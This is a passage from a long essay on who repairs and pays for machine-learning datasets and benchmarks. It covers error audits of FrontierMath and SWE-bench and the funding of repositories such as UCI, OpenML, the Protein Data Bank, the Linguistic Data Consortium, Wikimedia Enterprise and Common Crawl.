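In other repairs, scores changed much more than rankings. *HLE-Verified* (2026) revised questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test written by academic experts. Six leading models gained between 30 and 40 percentage points on the revised questions and less on the whole test. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reviewed the exam's physics questions and traced most of the errors it identified to the benchmark. After correction, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47 to 79 per cent and Fable 5 from 47 to 76. Their order stayed the same, but the old scores had made both models appear to fail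 about half of the questions.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had far more errors than its creators first thought. They originally estimated the error rate at 7 per cent, according to *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The next month, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) announced a new version that addressed errors in 42 per cent. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems, removed 12, published a list of changes and kept the old version available. Models' scores rose and their ranking stayed broadly the same, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the digital agency Digital Applied.

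One objection to all these repairs is that most auditors look for errors in the questions that models get wrong. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic-focused language model, used other AI models to review every question that at least one strong model got wrong, and removed 3,634 of 69,168 questions from 15 sets of tests. The paper acknowledges that this approach misses faulty questions that every model answers "correctly". Such audits find errors that lower models' scores but miss those that raise them, so the corrected scores may be somewhat too high.

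Another objection is that the new labels may only reflect AI models' answers. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports on a test of identifying which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence, which researchers had already corrected in 2022. A panel of models flagged 363 more labels, and people changed 211 of them. Under the new labels, GPT-5.5 gained 190 points on those 211 items and lost five. It can't have memorised the new labels, because they didn't exist when OpenAI trained it. But people saw the models' suggestions while deciding, which may have influenced them.

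The objection is stronger where labels record opinions. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined HH-RLHF, a dataset that records which of two chatbot answers people preferred. One AI judge confirmed 191 errors in the test portion, but only 38 remained when three AI judges from different companies had to agree. Changing all 191 labels might replace one set of preferences with another rather than fix errors.

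Correcting errors in a source dataset early can save work later. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced some benchmark errors to older datasets that benchmark creators had copied unchanged. It also found that one model agreed with the apparent mislabels 78 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for similar models. That model may have learned the benchmark's mistakes, which would have inflated its score.

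### When correction isn't enough

In 2024, OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether AI can fix problems in real software, to correct flaws in an older test. Experienced engineers reviewed 1,699 of the older test's tasks, with three people checking each one, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a new audit of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4 per cent of the tasks had serious flaws. That is about 82 tasks, so at least 16 per cent of the full set was seriously flawed. One task required a function with a particular name that the instructions never mentioned, so correct solutions failed.

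OpenAI stopped using the test instead of repairing it again, because models had also been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some official solutions, which were public on the web. Correcting a faulty task doesn't undo that training. This contamination becomes more likely as more people use and copy a public test, so for some benchmarks it makes more sense to plan a replacement than ten years of corrections.

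Replacement benchmarks need checking too. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspicious tasks. At half an hour per review, the 1,430 reviews would take 715 hours, compared with 38 hours for the flagged ImageNet pictures. The reviewers also found that 9.4 per cent of the tasks had tests weak enough for incomplete solutions to pass, an error that inflates scores.

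### Contests over training data

Experiments on training data have found larger and more immediate benefits. In *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), contestants competed to produce the best training data from a pool of web text containing 240 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Most machine learning contests instead give everyone the same data and ask for the best model. *DataComp-LM* fixed the models and the training procedure, so differences in the results on a standard set of 53 tests could be attributed to the data. The contest had several model sizes so that groups with little money could enter.

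The organisers' best dataset relied heavily on a program that scored web pages and kept those it rated highest. A model trained on it beat the previous best model with fully open data by 6.6 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, and took 40 per cent less computing to train. That would save $400,000 on each similar training run that previously cost $1 million. The two models differed in other ways, so the better data may not account for the whole saving.

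The creators of FineWeb, another large collection of web text released in 2024, tested their filters in a similar way, training small, otherwise identical models on different versions of the data and keeping the steps that improved the results. The models were tiny by current standards, but this design remains the cleanest way to measure how much a change to training data improves a model.

Data-selection contests measure the value of choosing data before training, which is different from the value of upkeep. A filter can discard a doubtful page because there are trillions of other words to use, but the steward of a medical dataset with 1,000 patients has to find the correct value for a doubtful entry. The contests also test data soon after it is ready, so they don't measure the effects of broken links, changes in the world or users keeping an old version for ten years. They also need accurate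 tests to decide which data is best. A review of MMLU cited by Wang and colleagues found errors in 6.49 per cent of its questions. Such errors affect every contestant and may not change the winner, but they make small differences harder to interpret.

None of these experiments compares a dataset maintained for years with a similar unmaintained one. A repository could run such an experiment by paying for the upkeep of a random half of 200 ageing datasets. After three years, it could compare the two halves by how many errors remained, how many users had the current version and how often new papers contained mistakes that correcting the dataset would have prevented.

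### Who gains from the improvements

A company that selects better training data keeps the savings on computing, so it has a good reason to pay for the work. The developers of Jais 3 likewise benefited from cleaning the tests they used to judge their own model, but other users of those tests benefit only if they get the corrections. The benefits of FrontierMath are partly private, since OpenAI funded its development and has exclusive access to part of it, but everyone can read the published scores.

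Correcting a public ranking helps researchers and companies choose a system, but it hurts those whose systems drop in rank. CHESS's creators would gain a lot if everyone adopted the corrections by Jin and colleagues, while the creators of the previous top system would have reason to prefer the old version. Finding that half of a famous test is wrong can now lead to a paper, although routine corrections still seldom do.

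The benefits of documentation are the most remote from the person who writes it. If Boyd's jewellery shops had been real, shoppers whom a biased system might mistake for thieves would have had the most to gain from the datasheet, and they would probably never have known it existed.

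## Datasets and repositories that live on grants and gifts

When the people who benefit from a dataset can't or won't pay for its upkeep, the money usually has to come from a grant or a donation. How much this helps depends on the amount, how long it lasts, and whether the recipient may spend it on maintaining existing data or only on making something new.

Funders of research services mostly pay for development. *Who Will Keep Research Data Infrastructure Open and Running?* (Gibson and Thaney, 2026) draws on records of 641 awards made by 28 funders between 2001 and 2024, involving 54 open services such as data repositories. About 65 per cent of the money that went directly to the services was for research and development, including new features, and less than a fifth was for operations. Far more money went to researchers whose projects relied on the services than to the services themselves.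 A researcher can win a grant to study data from the repository Dryad, for example, without Dryad receiving anything.

Research costs more than hosting, so this last imbalance doesn't prove that repositories are short of money. Dryad keeps more than 50 million files available on less than $2 million a year. Gibson and Thaney also have a stake in this, since Gibson runs Dryad and Thaney runs Invest in Open Infrastructure, which supports such services. The small share for operations is better evidence of a problem, because a repository generally can't use a grant for a new feature to answer emails or fix old records.

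### Repositories that run on university time

David Aha, then a PhD student, started the UCI repository, which hosts German Credit, in 1987 so that researchers could share datasets and their descriptions. He waited until he had 25 datasets before publicising it. Professors and PhD students have maintained it since, and the UCI Machine Learning Repository's website lists 14 past librarians and two current ones. By 2019 it had 469 datasets, which people had downloaded about 2 million times in the previous year, according to UC Irvine's *UCI Machine Learning Repository to Receive $1.8 Million Upgrade* (2019).

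The US National Science Foundation funded the upgrade of the UCI Machine Learning Repository with a grant of $1,792,952 that ran from October 2019 to September 2022, according to Grantome, a database of research grants. The grant was for building a new version of the repository, with richer descriptions, links to papers and automatic tables of results, and for research on extracting such information from papers. The project summary doesn't include any work on correcting existing datasets. The new website appeared in 2023, after the grant's planned end, and by November 2025 the repository had 690 datasets.

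The repository continued after its grant ended, and the errors in its German Credit dataset remained. In their 2024 paper, Longjohn and colleagues print the right and wrong codes for the dataset's housing column side by side. Rachel Longjohn and one of her three coauthors, Markelle Kelly, have served as the repository's librarians, so its curators knew about the error and had the correction. They may have been reluctant to change a donor's record, but a shortage of money is a poor explanation for leaving the 1994 entry unchanged.

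OpenML, the repository that still lists a 2014 copy of German Credit, has more money than its donations page shows. It has received €1,338.30 in total through that page, nearly all of it from one foundation, and has spent none of it. One of the few individual donors is Joaquin Vanschoren, a leading member of the project, who has given €62.

OpenML has never spent these donations, so it must run on other support, much of which is probably the working time of university employees. *OpenML* (Bischl, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2025), a review of the project's first ten years, has 17 authors. Six worked at Eindhoven University of Technology, four at LMU Munich, and most of the others at universities or research institutes. The review counts more than 1,500 publications that have drawn on the platform and describes building and maintaining OpenML as a "challenging, continuous community effort".

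Part of that effort goes into dealing with what Bischl and colleagues call technology drift, in which a resource, even an untouched dataset, becomes unusable because the software around it has changed. Salaried researchers can do this work as long as their employers and grants allow. But this support doesn't appear in any account of donations, so outsiders would have little warning if those researchers changed jobs.

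### A fund that lost its administrator

Lacuna Fund paid for datasets that machine learning lacked, especially in poorer countries, covering agriculture, climate, health and languages with little digital text. The Rockefeller Foundation, Google.org and Canada's International Development Research Centre started the fund in 2020. Unusually, its grants could pay for updating old datasets as well as creating new ones. In its farewell notice, Lacuna Fund (2025) counts more than 75 new datasets, 44 of them available through its website. The others may have been unfinished or hosted elsewhere.

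The fund had to move because its administrator was closing. On 12 May 2025, Meridian Institute (2025), an American non-profit that also ran many other projects, announced that it was in financial crisis and planned to shut down by the end of September. It blamed a decline in new work and the funding climate for American non-profits, as well as its already weak finances. A dataset in Kenya could therefore lose its support because an American administrator was in financial trouble, even if the foundations behind the fund still wanted to pay.

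In July 2025, Lacuna Fund handed over its leadership to the African Centre for Technology Studies, Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence, the African language research network Masakhane, and research groups at the University of Pretoria. The transfer kept the 44 datasets available. Until the new partners could build another site and a data repository, the datasets depended on the old website, which staff left online but no longer updated.

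ACTS was running the fund by January 2026, when its steering committee met in Nairobi to plan for the end of the current strategy. In *Advancing the AI Frontier in the Global South through Quality Datasets*, Soy reports from the meeting that the field needs to invest in people who can maintain datasets, update tools and manage long-term hosting. She also wants the fund to track who uses its data and what difference it makes, to justify further investment. Soy doesn't name a source of funding for this work, so the new partners may have taken on responsibility for the datasets without a lasting budget.

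### The Protein Data Bank

For more than fifty years, public money has paid for the upkeep of the Protein Data Bank (PDB), an open archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large biological molecules. Researchers founded it in 1971 with seven structures, and it now has more than 230,000. The US government has funded it continuously, according to *As the Protein Data Bank Thrives, Its Funding Is Renewed*, an announcement by Rutgers, the university that leads the PDB's American centre.

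Berman and Burley, in *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, give an unusually detailed account of what such an archive costs. Helen Berman helped found the PDB, and Stephen Burley directs the American centre, whose spending in 2023 looked like this:

| Task | Cost in 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Checking and adding 6,698 new structures | $2.8 million | About $420 per structure |
| Preserving all 214,070 structures | $2.2 million | About $10 per structure |
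| Distributing the data | $2.5 million | About 30 cents per internet address that visited |

The total was $7.5 million. Centres in Europe and Asia, which have their own budgets, checked the other 60 per cent of that year's new structures. Berman and Burley estimate that repeating the experiments behind the whole archive would cost about $21 billion, or roughly $98,000 per structure. At the 2023 rate, preserving the archive for a century would cost about 1 per cent of that $21 billion.

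Replacement cost is an imperfect measure of the archive's worth, because people might not want to repeat every experiment. The ratio is also so favourable because the experiments are expensive. The steward of a few thousand labelled photographs couldn't make the same argument, since people could label new ones fairly cheaply.

At $420 each, the cost of checking one protein structure, checking all 690 datasets in the UCI repository once would cost about $290,000, or a sixth of its NSF grant. A dataset probably takes longer to check than a protein structure, but even at three times the price, the work would cost about half the grant.

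Journals also helped the PDB succeed, because researchers who want credit for a paper usually have to deposit their data. Depositing a structure was voluntary at first, and by the 1980s researchers feared that valuable data would disappear. The biochemist Fred Richards and his colleagues organised a petition to make depositing data a condition of publication. The International Union of Crystallography published guidelines in 1989, and most journals that publish structures eventually adopted the requirement, as did many funders.

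The PDB then checks what depositors submit. Since 2008, anyone depositing a structure found with X-rays has also had to submit the underlying measurements, so software and expert staff can test whether the structure fits them. The resulting report goes to the depositor, and then to journal editors and reviewers. Checking structures is the staff's job, so they don't need to earn publications from it. The NeurIPS rules, by contrast, mostly require a description of the data, and nobody is paid to check that description against the data.

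The archive's most famous use came almost fifty years after its founding, when Google DeepMind used structures from the PDB to train AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. In 2020, AlphaFold2 won the field's main contest, often coming close to the accuracy of lower-resolution experiments. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. The founders could hardly have promised this result in a 1971 grant application, and a funder that evaluated the archive after three years would not have seen it.

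Even the PDB depends on grants that end. The current ones provide $49.4 million through 2028, up 44 per cent before inflation from $34.3 million for 2019 to 2023. The organisations that run it can also change. In 1998, a group led by Rutgers won the competition to replace Brookhaven National Laboratory in running the American centre. Since 2003, the American, European and Japanese centres have managed the archive jointly, and they all distribute the same data.

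The consequences of losing a grant or donation would differ greatly among the four cases:

| | Recorded money | What it is for | What would probably continue without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI repository | $1.8 million, 2019–2022 | Building a new version | Hosting, by students and professors, as has happened since 2022 |
| OpenML | €1,338 in donations | General support | Everything, since OpenML has spent none of it |
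| Lacuna Fund | Grants from several foundations since 2020 | Creating, expanding and updating datasets | Access to finished datasets, if the partners host them |
| Protein Data Bank, American centre | $49.4 million, through 2028 | Core operations | Copies at the other centres, but less checking of new structures |

Of the four, only the PDB has a large grant for everyday operations, and it also checks its data most thoroughly. One case can't prove that the money caused the quality, because the PDB also had support from journals and a scientific community that wanted the data. But the UCI repository shows that a large grant for a new system doesn't necessarily lead to corrections of old data.

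### New money in 2026

Several funders have recently announced programmes for datasets. The one closest to funding upkeep is NSF's *Unlocking Dataset Value for AI-Enabled Scientific Discovery* (2026), which offers between $60 million and $100 million for 25 to 50 awards. The main grants last up to three years and provide at most $2 million each, or $5 million for especially ambitious projects. Applicants must improve existing datasets, and collecting entirely new data is out of scope. NSF explains that earlier research has produced many valuable datasets that other scientists can't easily find, combine or use with AI.

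The programme's rules give more weight to long-term care than most programmes' rules do. Applicants have to explain who will control access, when they would retire the dataset, how other researchers can contribute and how they plan to sustain the project. Reviewers assess the plan for sustaining it. NSF also recognises that many datasets have no clear owner, which was a problem in several of the companies that Gopinath and colleagues studied.

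But the programme still rewards new work. Reviewers consider the "novelty and transformative potential" of the proposed improvements, so a team that only wanted to fix errors and answer emails would struggle to compete. The measures of success include new datasets, new techniques and trained students, but not corrected errors or years of reliable upkeep. NSF plans to invite applications every November, so a team could apply again after three years, though it would presumably need another new idea. The awards may also include terms that let the government end them early for its own convenience. Applications for the first round were due on 4 November 2026, so there are no results yet.

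A separate NSF programme pays for the systems that store and connect data. NSF acknowledged at the launch that it had no other dedicated funding for operating data systems on a national scale. It has since awarded $83 million to six named projects and several smaller planning grants. The projects will link repositories with computing centres, describe data automatically and help researchers find it. This should lower the cost of hosting datasets, but someone who knows the subject will still have to correct the data.

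Helmholtz Imaging's *From Organoids to Earth Observation* (2026) reports that the German Research Foundation, Germany's main research funder, is spending about €22 million on 51 projects over two years, or about €430,000 per project. One project will standardise microscope images of organoids, small clusters of cells that imitate organs. Another will turn years of maps made by disaster experts into a dataset for training AI.

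Marie Piraud, who is working on the organoid project, says that under ordinary research grants, data is a means to an end, so researchers rarely curate it beyond what their paper needs. She adds that laboratories leave good images on local drives because they are seldom rewarded for sharing them. The German programme deals with both problems while the datasets are being built, but the costs continue afterwards. If keeping each dataset usable cost 5 per cent of its original grant a year, the 51 projects would need about €1.1 million a year in total from the third year onwards. This is small compared with the original spending, but it would have to come from 51 separate budgets unless the funder or the host institutions planned for it.

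The largest of these sums comes from a private donor, the OpenAI Foundation, which is giving more than $125 million in grants to create and preserve health data, according to *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026). Mahajan and Trefethen give a reason close to the public-goods argument, which is that some valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution gains enough to pay for them.

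Two of the three projects they describe will mainly create data. OpenADMET will measure how potential drugs behave in the body, and a project at the University of North Carolina will study the targets of personalised cancer vaccines. The third, CTD Commons, is closer to preservation because it will try to acquire and publish documents from failed drug programmes, which companies usually keep private.

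The three projects will need different amounts of upkeep. A document about a drug that failed ten years ago won't change, so CTD Commons may need little more than storage once it has removed anything private. OpenADMET plans contests in which participants predict results they haven't seen. It will need new measurements for each contest, because a test loses its value once the answers are public. None of the three descriptions covers who will pay for upkeep after the grant ends. The foundation could reduce the risk of a funding gap by setting aside part of each grant for the years after the research ends.

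### When a government stops paying

Public funding can end before anyone has arranged a replacement. Since early 2025, the US government has cut staff and spending at many of the agencies that maintain scientific data. Machine learning can come to depend on archives built for other purposes, as it did with AlphaFold2.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) announced the retirement of at least 25 databases and products between April and June 2025, according to Physics Today's *Scientists scramble to save threatened federal research databases* (2025). One indexed mud and rock samples from sea and lake beds, which are held at nearly 30 repositories around the world. Without the index, researchers would have had to contact each repository separately. A service at Columbia University agreed to take it over within about two weeks, but it began by copying the frozen database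 and had no settled plan for adding new samples.

The Atomic Spectra Database, which records the light that different atoms emit and absorb, was rescued in a similar way. A team of six at the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran it, and it received about 70,000 searches a month. When the team learned that it would be shut down, almost 5,600 people signed a petition, and the University of Maryland agreed to employ all six. The old database stayed online without updates while they moved. They expected to take a year and a half to get their laboratory, which supplies some of the data, fully working again.

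Volunteers have also downloaded more than a thousand federal datasets, web pages and tools. Their copies protect against deletion and are cheap to store. But copying a database doesn't correct its errors or add next year's measurements. The scientist in charge of the Keeling curve, a record of carbon dioxide in the air that began in 1958, is worried about money for continuing the measurements, but not about losing the old data, because it takes up so little space.

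A whole programme, such as the Demographic and Health Surveys, which cover more than 90 countries, is much harder to replace. Gibson and Thaney describe how researchers lost access in early 2025, when the US Agency for International Development suspended the programme's databases. In Malawi, the data had informed HIV treatment for about a million people. An emergency grant from the Gates Foundation restored access to the existing data, but surveys in 23 countries are still incomplete or unanalysed. The programme will need funding again when the grant ends after three years.

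A speaker at a 2026 conference said that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had also taken down roughly 30 per cent of the public health datasets on its website and never restored some of them, according to Clinical Research News' *The Invisible Infrastructure* (2026). Invest in Open Infrastructure's *Investing in resilient infrastructure to safeguard scientific knowledge* (2026) attributes such losses to political shifts as well as budgets, and announces $600,000 for planning how to protect threatened data. That sum can pay for coordination, but hardly for running the archives. Earth Science Information Partners' *Repository Resilience in Practice* (2026) reports that repositories often face unstable funding, political disruption, staff losses and technical problems all at once.

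The threat to future grants has been larger than the cuts Congress has agreed to. For the 2026 financial year, the president requested $3.9 billion for NSF, a reduction of 56.9 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Congress later passed its own budget for NSF, according to the Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*, so the request shows what grant holders risked losing rather than what they lost. A proposed cut can still do harm, because a curator who expects to lose a job in six months may leave before Congress decides.

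### The repositories that disappeared

Surviving repositories are much easier to study than those that have closed. In *Disappearing repositories*, Strecker, Pampel and colleagues used a registry of research data repositories to identify 191 that had shut down. Gibson and Thaney, who cite this research, add that more than half of the closures have happened since 2018. Funding may have become less reliable, but there may also be more repositories now, or the registry may have become better at recording closures.

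The count of closures is probably too low, because a laboratory web page with one dataset would rarely have been listed in a registry. But a closure doesn't always destroy the data, since another service may have taken it over, as Columbia did with NOAA's index.

Studying only the repositories that survive can also give the wrong idea of what keeps data available. Suppose students start 100 repositories and public agencies start ten, and thirty years later ten of the student repositories and six of the public ones are still running. The survival rate is 10 per cent for the student repositories and 60 per cent for the public ones. But most of the survivors are student projects, so someone who looked only at them might conclude that student volunteers are the best stewards. The UCI repository is a success, but nobody knows how many similar projects ended when a student graduated.

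The same problem affects estimates of what public data is worth. Gibson and Thaney cite a return of $141 for every dollar spent on the Human Genome Project, and the PDB's supporters can point to a Nobel Prize. Economists choose to study such projects partly because they succeeded. The average dataset surely returns much less, and for some datasets the best decision is to archive the files and stop paying for updates.

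NSF could avoid this problem in its new programme by recording every dataset it funds now and checking all of them five years after their grants end. It would then know how many had failed as well as which had become famous.

### Proposals for a permanent steward

Gibson and Thaney want funders to set aside 10 to 15 per cent of research grants for data infrastructure. They also want universities to include it in their budgets, foundations to pool money for operations, and every essential service to have more than one source of income. The last suggestion fits the evidence well, since Lacuna Fund and the health surveys both had problems when a single organisation failed or withdrew.

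Ten per cent seems too high as a general rule. NSF's budget for 2025 was about $9.1 billion. Not all of that goes to research grants, but 10 per cent of the whole budget would be $910 million a year, more than 450 times what Dryad spends. Gibson and Thaney show that many services need steadier money, but they don't add up the amount needed.

The Center for Open Science, which runs a platform for sharing research, proposes charging funders based on use. In *The Deal of the Century*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, it suggests that funders could, for example, pay $1,000 for each verified project on the platform, which would bring in $1.5 million to $2 million a year. The plan depends on researchers naming their funders, which they currently do for about 1 per cent of the platform's public material. A funder might prefer that researchers not name it, since it would have to pay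 each time they did, unless it also made naming it a condition of the grant.

A single national body could also take responsibility for datasets. The National AI Research Resource is an American programme that gives researchers computing power and data. While it was still a proposal, Arvind Narayanan argued in Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts* that it should look after its datasets throughout their lives. He proposed that it give each dataset a DOI, offer standard licences and let creators message users, for example about errors. It would also take reports of misuse, review the ethics of proposed research and look more closely at plans to release derivatives.

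A body like this would have some power to enforce its rules, because researchers who ignored them could lose access to its computers. It could also have passed on Grömping's correction, at least to people who had got the data from it. NSF now leads a pilot and has chosen ten datasets for it, including underwater images and terrain maps. The pilot will make these datasets easier to find and use, but that is a smaller commitment than the stewardship Narayanan proposed.

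The cuts since 2025 are a strong argument against relying on any one government. The Transmitter's *Science must step away from nationally managed infrastructure* calls for organisations that span several countries and are run by researchers and university libraries, so that no single government can shut them down. The PDB already works partly like this, since centres on three continents hold the same data. But most of its money still comes from national governments and public research bodies, and each country has some reason to let the others pay.

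## Datasets paid for by members, customers and companies

A government can let other governments pay for an open archive because its researchers get the data either way. A consortium that supplies data only to paying members prevents this, but it excludes people who can't afford the fee. Companies that need data can instead donate to an open archive or buy private data that nobody else sees. Who pays also affects what happens when someone finds an error.

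### The Linguistic Data Consortium

The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), at the University of Pennsylvania, supplies recordings, transcripts and texts to people who build speech recognition, translation and other language software. It began in 1992 with money from DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA had several teams working on the same tasks with the same data, and wanted a permanent organisation to distribute it. The first grant required the consortium to become self-supporting through membership and licence fees, according to *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022), a history by LDC's own staff.

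The Linguistic Data Consortium charges these fees for a calendar year:

| | Standard (16 of the year's datasets) | Subscription (all of the year's datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Universities, other non-profits and the US government | $2,400 | $3,850 |
| Companies | $24,000 | $27,500 |

A whole organisation can share one Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) membership and keep using the data after it leaves, according to LDC's *Membership Benefits*. LDC has published an average of about 36 datasets a year since 2004, so a university with a subscription pays roughly $107 per dataset and a company pays $764. This is a crude way of charging users according to what the data is worth to them. LDC doesn't have to ask them what it is worth, because an organisation that wants to develop commercial technology has to buy the more expensive membership.

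LDC has raised its standard fee only once, in 2005. Adjusted for inflation, the fee in 2021 was 63 per cent of its 1992 level. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *Invitation to Join for Membership Year 2014* (2013) lists the same prices as the table. The catalogue kept growing over the same three decades, and the Linguistic Data Consortium (2026) now reports 1,000 holdings. This is good evidence that fees can support a repository for a long time.

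Fees cover publication and distribution at the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), but government research programmes have paid for much of the new data, so LDC is weaker evidence that fees can pay for creating data. LDC doesn't disclose its budget, so outsiders can't tell how much either kind of income subsidises the other. Of its roughly 40 full-time staff in 2021, four handled memberships, publications, licences and delivery. If each of those four cost $100,000 a year, 15 company subscriptions or 104 university subscriptions would pay for them. The other staff include people who collect and label data, and paying for all 40 at the same rate would take 146 company subscriptions or 1,039 university subscriptions.

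The fees exclude individual researchers and poor institutions. A fee of $2,400 is small for a large American university but prohibitive for many others. The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) gives some students free data, but *LDC February 2025 Newsletter* (2025) lists only two recipients for that spring, one in Australia and one in Vietnam.

### How LDC corrects and withdraws data

CoreTrustSeal's *Core Trustworthy Data Repositories Requirements* (2021), LDC's application to renew its certificate as a trustworthy repository, describes how LDC maintains its datasets. Staff check the format and documentation of new datasets before publication. Later, they fix bugs and convert old files, such as speech recordings in obsolete formats, to newer formats. They make small corrections in place, record them in an internal log and mention them in the public description. LDC keeps whatever it removes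 so that it can recreate the earlier state. For a major correction, LDC publishes a new dataset with its own version number and keeps the old one available.

That last rule gives LDC a reason to do major repairs. A new edition is one more publication for the year's members, so it helps justify their fees. In January 2026, LDC published second editions of CALLHOME Japanese, a collection of telephone calls from the 1990s, and its accompanying dictionary. Unlike most corrections in machine learning, a new edition brings the steward something close to both money and a publication. However, people who licensed the first edition may have to pay again for the second.

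Small corrections bring in no extra money, and the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) doesn't promise to make them. Under its *Not-for-Profit Membership Agreement*, LDC supplies data "as-is", with no guarantee that it matches its documentation, and members may not pass the data on. Grömping could correct German Credit and republish it without asking anyone. With an LDC dataset, she could have published a corrected code table, but she would have needed LDC's cooperation to distribute corrected files.

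LDC has much more control over a withdrawal than the creators of DukeMTMC had. In February 2024, LDC announced that the provider of the New York Times Annotated Corpus, a large collection of the newspaper's articles, had withdrawn the corpus. At the same time, LDC removed three derivatives, including one published three months earlier, because they contained the same articles. It gave no reason for the withdrawal, though the newspaper had sued OpenAI over the use of its articles less than two months before. LDC could find the derivatives because they were in its own catalogue, and it knows whom to contact because every licensee has signed an agreement.

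Organisations that already had a licence could keep using all four datasets after the withdrawal, but newcomers could no longer get them. A newcomer who wants to check an old result on the corpus therefore has to find someone who licensed it before then.

LDC could close if companies and universities stopped seeing a reason to join, perhaps because enough free speech and text data was available elsewhere. The University of Pennsylvania would then own LDC's property, and the university's library holds copies of most of the datasets. In 2021, LDC was still considering how people outside the university would get access if LDC closed. The library had paused deposits of LDC's datasets for a time while it reorganised.

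### MLCommons and Mozilla

LDC's members pay for data that outsiders can't have, whereas the companies and universities in MLCommons, the consortium that developed the Croissant format, support datasets that anyone can use. A company could download these datasets without joining, but some may join mainly because of MLPerf, the set of tests of how fast computers run machine learning that MLCommons is best known for. Chip makers have an obvious interest in having a say in those tests.

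On its page *Datasets*, the MLCommons working group for datasets makes an unusually clear commitment to upkeep. It criticises most public datasets for being small, static or restricted to research, and promises data that is large, actively maintained and open to commercial use. Its first project was People's Speech, a collection of speech recordings about 100 times as large as other open ones at the time.

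The page gives no budget, no schedule for new versions and no procedure for reporting errors. Both deliverables it lists are releases of People's Speech, and the second is meant to cover 1,000 languages. Adding languages is easier to present to members than a year spent correcting transcripts. MLCommons also notes that ImageNet cost less than half a million dollars and arguably gave rise to modern machine learning. This is a good argument for paying for datasets, but a poor guide to the likely return, because ImageNet is one of the most successful datasets ever made.

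Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, relies on volunteers instead of members for Common Voice, a speech dataset it started in 2017. Volunteers record themselves reading sentences aloud, and others listen and vote on whether each recording matches the text. This provides a basic check without paid annotators. Mozilla publishes the results free in numbered versions. It pays for the staff and servers with help from outside funders, including $1.5 million from the chip maker Nvidia in 2021.

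People who vote on individual Common Voice recordings can catch a misread sentence, but not a problem with the whole collection, such as a shortage of older speakers. The project also depends on Mozilla, which gets most of its income from search engines, mainly Google, that pay to appear in Firefox. A change in the browser business could therefore end the dataset's upkeep.

In 2025 Mozilla opened the Mozilla Data Collective, a site where communities can share datasets on their own terms, and made it the only official source of new Common Voice downloads. This gives a community that recorded its own language more control than a public download would. It also adds a step for users, whose old code may no longer find the files. The site is about a year old, so it is too early to know whether communities will keep their data up to date or whether users will pay for it.

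### Wikipedia's paying customers

Wikipedia's articles are free for anyone to copy, and AI developers have used them for years. Some of these companies also pay the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the site, for a service called Wikimedia Enterprise, which provides the same articles at higher speeds and volumes than they could get by copying web pages. Customers include Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity, according to *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity*, but the prices are secret.

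This solves the public-goods problem. The foundation can't charge for the articles, but it can charge for fast and reliable delivery, because it can refuse that to anyone who hasn't paid. Readers still get the articles for free, and the company doesn't have to build its own system to collect millions of pages.

In the year to June 2025, Wikimedia Enterprise's revenue rose by 148 per cent to $8.3 million, while its expenses were $4.4 million. This was its first full year of profit, and it had repaid the Wikimedia Foundation's investment. Its revenue was only 4 per cent of the foundation's total, which implies a total of about $208 million. Most of the rest came from donations. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, reported record revenue for the foundation that year.

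Wikimedia Enterprise's customers have little power over the Wikimedia Foundation, because if they all left, it would lose $3.9 million in profit, just under 2 per cent of its revenue. But Enterprise also can't replace donations any time soon. That could become a problem if people get Wikipedia's contents from chatbots, since fewer would then visit the site, see its appeals for money or start editing.

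Errors are easier to fix on Wikipedia than in the other collections discussed here, because anyone can correct an article and the site keeps every earlier version. If German Credit's code table had been a Wikipedia article, a reader who noticed that "own" and "rent" were swapped could have fixed it within minutes. Someone else could have changed it back, so each page needs enough informed volunteers watching it. Enterprise can deliver corrections to its customers quickly, but it can't make them retrain a model on the new text. The customers' fees don't go to the editors, who do most of the upkeep unpaid.

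### Common Crawl and its donors

Common Crawl is a small American non-profit that copies billions of web pages a month and gives the archive away. It is one of the main sources of text for large language models. *Common Crawl Foundation*, a profile on the website of a network of web archives, reports that the archive is larger than 9 petabytes (9 million gigabytes) and that over 10,000 research papers had cited it by 2024.

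For about 15 years, almost all of Common Crawl's money came from the family foundation of its founder, Gil Elbaz. Its income and spending then grew quickly, as these figures from Grantable's *Commoncrawl Foundation*, a summary of its tax filings, show:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $451,000 | $1,298,000 | $1,468,000 |
| Expenses | $170,000 | $600,000 | $1,327,000 |

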